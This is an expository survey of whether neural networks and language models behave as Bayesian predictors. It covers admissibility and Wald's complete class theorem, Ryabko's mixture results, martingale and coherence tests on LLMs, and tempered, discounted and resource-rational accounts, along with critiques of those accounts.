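In decision theory, one predictor *dominates* another if its expected loss is no higher on any task and is lower on at least one. A predictor is *admissible* if no other predictor dominates it. Under certain conditions, every predictor that is not optimal for any prior is dominated by one that is optimal for some prior. Ryabko (2016) discusses this result, the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*.

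Being suboptimal for the training prior is much less serious than being dominated. For example, the rule that adds half a head and half a tail to the counts is suboptimal for coins with uniformly drawn biases but optimal for another prior. Even always predicting 1/2 is admissible, because any other predictor has a higher loss on a fair coin. It is Bayesian for someone certain that the coin is fair. A predictor can therefore be admissible without learning anything.

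The one-toss rule fails this test too. With a coin of bias τ, neighbouring tosses differ with probability 2τ(1 − τ), and each change adds one bit to the loss. Over n tosses the rule's expected loss in bits is

1 + (n − 1)[0.585 + 2τ(1 − τ)]

The add-one rule's expected loss over n tosses is log₂(n + 1) plus the average of log₂[n!/(h!(n − h)!)] over the number of heads h. The two rules' losses are closest for a fair coin, where the one-toss rule's is slightly lower after nine tosses (9.680 bits against 9.692) and the add-one rule's is lower after ten (10.753 bits against 10.765). From then on, the add-one rule has the lower loss at every bias, and over 100 tosses the difference is at least 6.1 bits.

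For shorter sequences, averaging over orders gives a dominating predictor. In three tosses, the one-toss rule gives HHT, HTH and THH probabilities of 1/9, 1/18 and 1/9. The new predictor gives each of them the average, 5/54, and averages the orders of one head and two tails in the same way. This lowers the expected loss at every bias strictly between 0 and 1, because every coin produces the orders in each group equally often and the average of −log ρ is at least minus the logarithm of the average. As expected from the theorem, the new predictor is Bayesian. A prior split equally between coins with biases of about 0.245 and 0.755 gives the same probabilities.

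The averaging argument shows that a network is dominated if its predictions depend even slightly on the order of the tosses. A yes-or-no test is therefore too strict for trained networks, but the margin of domination is still informative. If a network has an excess loss of ε on its training distribution, no rival can beat it by more than ε on every task, because the rival's average lead over the training tasks is at most ε. More generally, a minimax argument for sequences of fixed length shows that the largest lead a rival can have on every task equals the smallest divergence D(ξ‖ρ) between any Bayes mixture ξ of those tasks and the network's predictor ρ. By this measure, a network can be far from the training prior's mixture and still be close to Bayesian under another prior.

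### When the best predictor is a Bayesian mixture

Wald's theorem needs conditions that are hard to verify for large classes of sources. Ryabko removes them for sequence prediction with log loss. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) shows that if some predictor's average error vanishes on every source in a class, the same is true of a Bayesian mixture of countably many sources from the class. The later *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* drops the assumption that such a predictor exists. It shows that for any class and any predictor, some mixture of sources from the class has a long-run average loss at least as low as the predictor's on every source in the class.

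A predictor that does well in the long run could still start poorly. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (Ryabko, 2018) shows that, at every length n, the mixture's total loss exceeds the other predictor's by at most about 8 log₂ n bits, apart from smaller terms. That is 53 bits for 100 symbols, so the bound is weak for short sequences of coin tosses. For a million symbols it is 159 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol. For some classes the extra loss must keep growing with n, though perhaps very slowly.

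These theorems compare losses, so they do not make the other predictor Bayesian. A mixture that does as well as the one-toss rule on every coin still makes different predictions. The choice of loss also matters. When no predictor's average error vanishes on the whole class, every predictor, including the Bayesian ones, is dominated under long-run average loss. Mixing a predictor half and half with a source on which its average error does not vanish removes the long-run error on that source. It adds at most one bit to the total loss on other sources, which disappears from the long-run average.

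All of this requires that the source belong to the class, as the training tasks do in meta-training. *Things Bayes can't do* gives a counterexample for sources outside the class. It uses a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3, and all the infinite sequences in which the long-run share of heads is 1/3. For each such sequence, there is an expert that assigns heads a probability of 1/3 as long as the data match that sequence. After the first mismatch, the expert predicts a third symbol, 2, with certainty forever.

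On any of these sequences, the matching expert loses 0.918 bits per symbol. A predictor that includes the 1/3 coin does as well in the long run, but a Bayesian mixture of the experts cannot. Each expert gives the first T symbols of its own sequence a probability of only about 2^(−0.918T), and there are so many sequences that the prior weight of the experts still matching the data is typically also about 2^(−0.918T). The mixture therefore loses at least 1.837 bits per symbol on average, more than the 1.585 bits of a uniform guess among three symbols. Ryabko points out that such a class must be uncountable. In a countable class, the earlier limit of log₂(1/w) bits on the mixture's extra loss holds for any data.

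### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

The tests so far look only at predictions. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when one may read a machine's internal states as beliefs. An interpretation has two parts, a set of hypotheses with a probability for each input under each hypothesis, and a map that assigns a belief b_y over the hypotheses to every state y. It is consistent if updating the state always agrees with updating the belief. Whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′,

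b_y′(h) = b_y(h) P(s | h) / Σ b_y(h′) P(s | h′)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′. If b_y gives an input probability zero, the condition allows any belief afterwards.

A machine that counts heads and tails satisfies this condition if each pair of counts is interpreted as the corresponding posterior over the coin's bias. A machine that stores only the difference between the counts can be read as inferring which of two particular coins is in use. The counting machine also has this second interpretation, so its behaviour alone does not determine what its states mean. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation with a single hypothesis. The condition does not refer to the actual source, so a machine's beliefs can satisfy it and still be wrong about the source.

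The condition still excludes a lot. One example is Hellman and Cover's three-state machine for guessing between two coins. When the machine sees a tail in its top state, it usually stays there but occasionally moves to the middle state. The same state and input can lead to either move, so the top and middle states must carry the same belief. The same argument applies at the bottom, so all three beliefs are equal and the machine has no informative interpretation as a reasoner about the two coins. A machine can therefore use limited memory near-optimally and still be incompatible with exact Bayesian updating.

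The one-toss rule has an informative interpretation only if the hypothesis can change over time. If the coin's bias is fixed, no informative interpretation also gives the rule's predictions of 2/3 and 1/3. Virgo and colleagues allow the hypothesis to change in a more general version, which they call filtering. The hidden variable is then the current symbol of the chain, and each memory state represents certainty about that symbol.

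Mikulik and colleagues tested a translation from the states of trained networks to Bayesian states, which is an approximate interpretation map. Its small errors are evidence that the networks nearly satisfy the condition on simple tasks. Virgo and colleagues define only exact interpretations and leave approximate ones to later work, so they give no threshold for "nearly". Tempered or resource-limited updating would also need its own condition.

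### Tests on language models

Falck and colleagues applied the martingale test to language models released between 2020 and 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, the prompt contained 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The model then continued the sequence many times, and they checked whether the average toss drifted and whether tosses at different distances were correlated as they should be. They ran the same checks on an exact Bayesian predictor for comparison.

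Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian predictor's 95 percent interval, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 tosses, the models left the interval much more often. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the spread of the models' implied estimates shrank as the prompt grew. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference requires.

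Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Long runs are a harsh test, as they acknowledge. A model with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step has a 22 percent chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps, and a 63 percent chance in 100. More basically, the condition applies only to a reasoner who treats the data as exchangeable. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, and people who make up "random" coin tosses tend to alternate between heads and tails too often. A Bayesian whose hypotheses included such people would fail the test despite reasoning correctly. The results count against Bayesian inference about a fixed coin, the hypothesis Falck and colleagues set out to test, but not against every Bayesian account of language models.

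In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and read the exact probability of each option from the model. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Supplying five answers from separate runs at the start removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning the model to be consistent with itself also reduced the drift, without loss of accuracy. As Kim and colleagues note, a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not establish it, since individual runs could still drift in opposite directions.

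Another approach tests whether the probabilities a model states at a single time are coherent, meaning consistent with each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) scores forecasts about the stock market by the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Models differed more in coherence than in accuracy, and the more accurate models tended to be more coherent. The score also depended strongly on how the researchers asked for the probabilities. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks for related probabilities in independent chats and then, as a separate case, together in one chat. Only the independent chats test whether all of a model's answers come from a single distribution. Neither paper's test involves updating on data, so a model could pass both and still violate Bayes' rule when it learns.

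*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that sensitivity to order refutes exact Bayesian prediction but may add little to total log loss. This agrees with the bound on domination, which implies that if a predictor's excess loss is small, its violations of exchangeability can add only a little loss on average.

### Recovering a prior from generated sequences

We can ask which prior a network trained on known tasks has acquired. In their coin experiment, Aswadi and colleagues use a method they call *predictive Monte Carlo*, which counts each sequence the network generates as one draw from its implied prior or, after a prompt, from its implied posterior.

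They also applied it to networks trained on a few fixed tasks. After training on eight regression tasks, a network's implied prior was concentrated near those eight. Given eight examples from one of these tasks, the network's implied posterior closely matched that of the memorizing predictor. Networks trained on eight urns or four Markov chains behaved similarly, though the match was less clear for the chains.

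On unfamiliar prompts, the implied posterior for urns and chains still resembled the memorizing one. In regression, when the prompt came from a new task, the implied posterior matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network departs from both on such prompts or the method stopped working.

The second possibility arises because the method assumes that the network's predictions converge as a run continues. For urns and regression, either exchangeability or the martingale condition guarantees this. A weaker sufficient condition is that the expected drifts over all steps have a finite sum. Aswadi and colleagues verified none of these conditions for their networks. Other researchers tried to check the finite-sum condition for TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from small tables of data, but the test needs so many generated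 sequences that the results were inconclusive. A match between the recovered distribution and a known posterior is good evidence that the method worked, but that evidence is missing when the distribution matches no known posterior.

The method can fail on simple rules. If the one-toss rule generates its own sequence, the share of heads approaches 1/2 whatever the prompt. The method would then recover a posterior concentrated on a fair coin, which predicts 1/2 after a head, while the rule predicts 2/3. Comparing the network's predictions with those of the recovered posterior would reveal this error.

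The rule that moves halfway after each toss would pass that comparison. Its runs eventually become all heads or all tails, so the method recovers a prior split equally between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. After one head, three quarters of the runs end up all heads, which matches the rule's prediction of 3/4. But updating the recovered prior by Bayes' rule would make the two-headed coin certain after one head. To detect the mismatch, one has to compare this updated prior with the posterior recovered from the longer prompt.

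## Bayesian accounts of suboptimal prediction

A network can miss the exact Bayesian prediction and still respond to evidence in a roughly Bayesian way. Several accounts of such predictors keep part of Bayesian inference but change how strongly evidence counts, what the posterior minimizes, or which procedures are available to the predictor. Each account has adjustable parameters, so a fair test for all of them is to fit a few parameters to some of a predictor's behaviour and check whether the account predicts the rest.

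### Raising the likelihood to a power

*Tempering* keeps the hypotheses and the prior fixed and raises the likelihood to a power η, the only fitted parameter. *Universal priors* reports a posterior of this kind, the α-posterior, for transformers tested on new sequence lengths. For h heads in n tosses, the add-one rule becomes (ηh + 1)/(ηn + 2), so eight heads in ten tosses give 0.75 at η = 1 and 5/7, about 0.71, at η = 0.5.

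An exponent below 1 is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a record lists every toss twice, so eight heads in ten tosses appear as 16 in 20. The ordinary rule gives 17/22, or 0.77, while η = 0.5 restores the correct 0.75. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses an exponent for this reason in a system where a language model estimates the likelihoods, although the researchers chose the exponent's value on the same sample they used for evaluation. Tempering can also help when every hypothesis is false. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted models that assume equal noise everywhere to data with uneven noise. The exact posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the data grew. Their remedy learns η from the data, which tends to give small values in such cases.

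It can be hard to tell whether a network is tempering or using a different prior. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by η gives (h + 1/η)/(n + 2/η). At η = 0.5, this is exact Bayesian inference with a prior that adds two heads and two tails to the counts, so no sequence of tosses could distinguish the two descriptions.

No prior over biases reproduces tempered updating for two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. If the coins start out equally likely, exact updating favours the 0.8 coin by 4 to 1 after one head. Tempering with η = 0.5 favours it by only 2 to 1, which gives heads a probability of 0.6. A second head would raise this to 0.68 and a tail would return it to 0.5, so the expected next prediction is 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.608. Exact updating under any prior over biases satisfies the martingale condition, which requires the expected next prediction to equal the current one, but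 here it is 0.008 higher. The difference is small, but researchers can read a network's probabilities precisely enough to detect it.

Such tests need short histories because tempering has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples, as *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows. For example, after 80 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.788 with η = 0.5 and 0.794 under the ordinary rule.

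### Discounting older tosses

Unlike tempering, which weakens all tosses equally, *discounting* weakens older tosses more. It multiplies the counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new toss. The prediction is still the share of heads in the two counts. At γ = 1 this is ordinary updating. In a long sequence with γ below 1, the latest toss carries a weight of 1 − γ, and each earlier toss carries γ times the weight of the one after it.

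In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) fitted this rule to language models. They wrote sequences of 100 tosses into the prompt, with a bias of 0.75 for the first 50 tosses and 0.25 for the rest. At each step, they read the model's probabilities of "heads" and "tails" and rescaled them to sum to 1. They then found the γ that best matched each model's predictions.

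| Model | γ, base version | γ, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | – |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | – |

Five of the eight values of the discount factor γ are below 0.7, which is a heavy discount, although Gupta and colleagues describe the models as making local Bayesian updates with a "slight discount factor". At γ = 0.31, the latest toss carries 69 percent of the weight. Gupta and colleagues also write that instruction-tuned models generally have lower values, which is true of two of the three pairs but not of Mistral.

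They attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors. Before any tosses, every model favoured heads. Telling a base model the coin's bias in words barely changed its prediction, whereas three example tosses improved it considerably. But a starting preference for heads fades as tosses accumulate, so it cannot explain a γ of 0.31 over 100 tosses.

The design makes a low γ hard to interpret. A Bayesian who expects the bias to change should also give old tosses less weight, and here the bias did change. The fitted values are therefore evidence against inference about a fixed coin, but they don't rule out exact inference about a switching one. Testing the same models on a coin that never switches would help distinguish exact inference from a fixed discount on old tosses. If the models always discount at γ = 0.31, their predictions for a fair coin should keep fluctuating, with a standard deviation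 of about 0.36, however long the sequence. The predictions of a Bayesian who is unsure how often coins switch would stabilize. Gupta and colleagues report no such test on new sequences.

The martingale test cannot detect this form of discounting. With counts a and b, the expected new count of heads is γa + a/(a + b) and the new total is γ(a + b) + 1. Their ratio is a/(a + b), the current prediction, for every γ. With γ = 0.5 and both counts starting at 1, the rule is the earlier one that moves halfway to 1 or 0 after each toss. A predictor whose response to a toss does not fade at a constant rate as more tosses follow would refute the account.

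Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, used a die whose favoured face changed after 50 rolls and a normal distribution whose mean jumped from 2 to −2. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for all six models they tested. They conclude that the models are good discounted updaters because the divergence between model and fitted rule was typically less than 13 percent of the total error. However, the rest of the error is the divergence between the fitted rule and the true source, which is bound to be large just after a jump and depends on the language model only through γ. A small share is therefore weak evidence of a good fit. They also judged the fit on the same sequences they used to estimate γ.

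Zhang and colleagues also mean something different by "discounting" than Gupta and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues raise the whole posterior to the power γ, which leaves a uniform prior unchanged, whereas Gupta and colleagues' rule also shrinks the extra head and tail that the prior adds to the counts. With γ = 0.5, the predicted probability of heads after a long run of heads approaches 0.75 under the first rule and 1 under the second. A study that compared the two rules on long runs could rule out at least one of them.

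Later results are a problem for both, and for tempering. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin tosses, one per turn of a conversation. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 1/2. The larger models' predictions frequently moved towards 0 or 1 while the Bayesian prediction remained moderate. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.75, a rule that starts at 1/2 and then tempers or discounts cannot give heads a probability above 0.75 on average over many sequences, whatever η or γ is. If the larger models' averages exceed that limit, no choice of the parameter will fit them.

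The distortion may happen after the inference, when the model turns its estimate into an output. Squaring the odds, for example, turns a probability of 0.75 into 0.9. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) allows for this by measuring coherence with a correlation, which is more robust to such rescaling. Adding an output exponent would make the Bayesian account consistent with the distorted outputs, but it would also add another fitted parameter. The smaller models in *BayesBench* also gave visibly different predictions when all the tosses appeared in a single prompt, so a value of η or γ fitted to one format might not apply to the other.

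### Bayes' rule as the solution of a minimization

Tempering is one case of a more general idea, which starts from a property of exact updating. Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, asked which belief q over the tasks τ makes the information coming out of an inference as close as possible to the information going in. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimize is

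F(q) = Σ q(τ)[−ln P(x | τ)] + D(q‖P)

The first term is the expected log loss on the data x under the belief q, and the second is the divergence from q to the prior P. Combining the logarithms gives F(q) = D(q‖posterior) − ln ξ(x). Only D(q‖posterior) depends on q, so the posterior is the unique minimizer.

With the coins of biases 0.2 and 0.8, keeping equal confidence in both after one head results in a penalty of 0.916 nats, all from the fit to the data. Becoming certain of the 0.8 coin gives the same total, of which 0.693 nats comes from moving away from the prior. The posterior, which assigns the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.8, has a total penalty of 0.693 nats.

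Zellner called Bayes' rule "100% efficient" because it makes the input and output information equal. In a published comment, José Bernardo objected that the argument is only as strong as the case for the criterion, and he found Zellner's measure of the information in the likelihood unconvincing. *Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) traces the mathematical result to earlier work, from 1975, and treats the loss, the divergence and the set of allowed beliefs as three separate choices. Exact Bayesian updating is one setting of the three, and changing any of them gives a different rule.

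*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) allows losses other than log loss. Its rule multiplies the prior by exp(−w × loss), so someone who cares only about the median of a population can use the absolute distance from the median, without modelling the whole population. The weight w sets how much the data count relative to the prior. With log loss, w is the tempering exponent η. With squared error and w = 1, a head favours the 0.8 coin over the 0.2 coin by a factor of e^(0.64 − 0.04), or 1.82. On these two coins, that is indistinguishable from tempering with η = 0.43, so we could not identify the loss from a good fit there.

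Changing the weight of the divergence gives tempering again. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) derives this for a broad class of models, in which doubling the weight halves the exponent. Changing the type of divergence has a larger effect. If D(P‖q) replaces D(q‖P), the belief in the 0.8 coin after one head is 0.756. After ten heads, the 0.2 coin still has a probability of about 0.035, compared with about one in a million under Bayes' rule.

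The result of this rule also depends on whether the data are processed together or one at a time. Updating on two heads together gives the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.851, but updating on them one at a time gives 0.891. Bayes' rule gives 0.941 either way. Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within their framework, only the divergence D(q‖P) avoids this inconsistency. Their version can therefore be refuted. If the loss treats all tosses alike, a predictor whose beliefs depend on the order of the tosses does not follow their version, which rules out every discounted rule above.

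Limited capacity restricts the set of allowed beliefs. Suppose a reasoner can give the 0.8 coin a probability of only 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Starting from 0.5, it moves to 0.9 after one head, because that is the allowed value with the lowest F. If it then forgets the toss and treats 0.9 as its new prior, a second head leaves it there and a tail returns it to 0.5. This is exactly the plain three-state counter from the work on finite memory. Restricted updating therefore gives a simple description of a machine that exact Bayesian updating cannot describe.

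Statisticians developed these rules to guide data analysis with imperfect models, not to describe networks. If we use them to describe a network, they are compatible with any predictor unless we fix the loss, the divergence and the allowed beliefs in advance. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that any belief is optimal if the objective is to minimize the distance to that belief, and they call such an objective "tautological". Similarly, any predictor counts as Bayesian if we can choose the prior to suit it.

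### The best procedure at a given cost

*Resource rationality* explains a predictor's suboptimality by the extra resources a better predictor would need. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun propose that a limited decision-maker maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for information processing. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making* (2021) explains that this penalty is proportional to the divergence from the prior.

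If the utility is the log-likelihood of the data, this objective is F with a weight on the divergence, and the solution is the tempered posterior. The formula is the same, but the claim is stronger, because η should rise when processing takes fewer resources. One could test this by fitting η to networks of several sizes, but not by fitting it to just one. The divergence term penalizes changes in belief, which is not the same as penalizing memory use or computing time. As its weight goes to zero, the solution puts all its probability on the best-fitting hypothesis instead of following Bayes' rule.

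A broader version optimizes over whole procedures. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the cognitive strategies that make the best use of limited time and computing power. For sequence prediction, we specify the available procedures and a penalty for the time and computing power each one uses, then look for the procedure with the lowest sum of loss and penalty.

Suppose a predictor remembers the last k tosses of coins whose biases are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each remembered toss adds a penalty of 0.02 bits to every prediction. Without the penalty, its loss is 1 bit with no memory and 0.918, 0.874, 0.846 and 0.827 bits with one to four tosses. The fourth toss reduces the loss by 0.019 bits, which is less than the penalty, so the best window is three tosses. If the coins have biases of 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the fourth toss reduces the loss by 0.024 bits and the fifth by 0.018,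 so the best window is four. A researcher who had measured the penalty could predict this change without fitting anything to the new coins.

Choosing a procedure optimally is different from updating by Bayes' rule within it. The ten-toss window applies the add-one rule exactly to the tosses it stores, but on fixed coins it uses its memory less effectively than a counter that stops early. Hellman and Cover's machine, by contrast, uses its few states almost optimally without Bayesian updating. Evidence that a network uses its capacity well is therefore not evidence that it contains anything like a posterior.

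The account fails if another available procedure strikes a better balance between prediction error and resource use than the one the predictor uses. To show this, a researcher has to measure resource use and list the alternatives independently of the behaviour. Otherwise they can always make the observed procedure optimal by assuming that all better ones need too many resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) address a related problem in *Resource-rational analysis*, that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation. They propose to narrow the possibilities by combining limits on what the mind can do with principles of rationality.

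### Can these accounts fit anything?

In 2011, the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticized what they called "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the practice of explaining behaviour by rational inference with little attention to mechanisms. A commentary on their article, *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011), described a wider habit of calling judgments optimal after seeing the data. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) argued that researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and utilities in so many ways that the models become unfalsifiable, and that Bayesian theories rarely predict data better than simpler alternatives.

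In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied to Jones and Love that nobody holds the position they attack, and that researchers in the field do study mechanisms and compare competing models. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that Bowers and Davis misdescribe how researchers use Bayesian models and do not test the framework against any specific alternative. Bowers and Davis responded that a Bayesian analysis has to start by assuming near-optimal behaviour, yet researchers then treat its success as evidence of optimality.

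The charge is right about the framework as a whole, because Bayes' rule has so many versions that one of them will fit almost any data. For a study of how people revise their beliefs when working with AI, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) lists weighted, discounted, coarse, sticky and threshold versions, among others. But an individual model with fixed ingredients can lose a comparison, as the reply says. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an example from an experiment in which people received an AI system's recommendations. It tested a flexible Bayesian rule that allows for a mistaken prior and a mistaken view of how reliable the recommendations are. Two other rules came closer to how people updated on average, including one that moves a belief a fixed share of the way towards a typical belief for that recommendation. The researchers estimated all three rules on the same data they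 used to compare them, so even this result shows only how well the rules fit those data, not how well they predict new data.

Predicting new behaviour is a harder standard, which the accounts meet to different degrees. The discount factors for language models do not yet meet it, since the published values describe the sequences they were fitted to, and the overconfident models in *BayesBench* suggest that the discounting rule would fail elsewhere. The α-posterior does better because its form follows from a model of the network and not only from a fit. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues also does better, though mainly by interpolation. The most direct success came from Dasgupta and colleagues, whose experiment on limited inference in people confirmed a prediction about new behaviour. Neither of these last two accounts requires the predictor to apply Bayes' rule exactly to each new observation.
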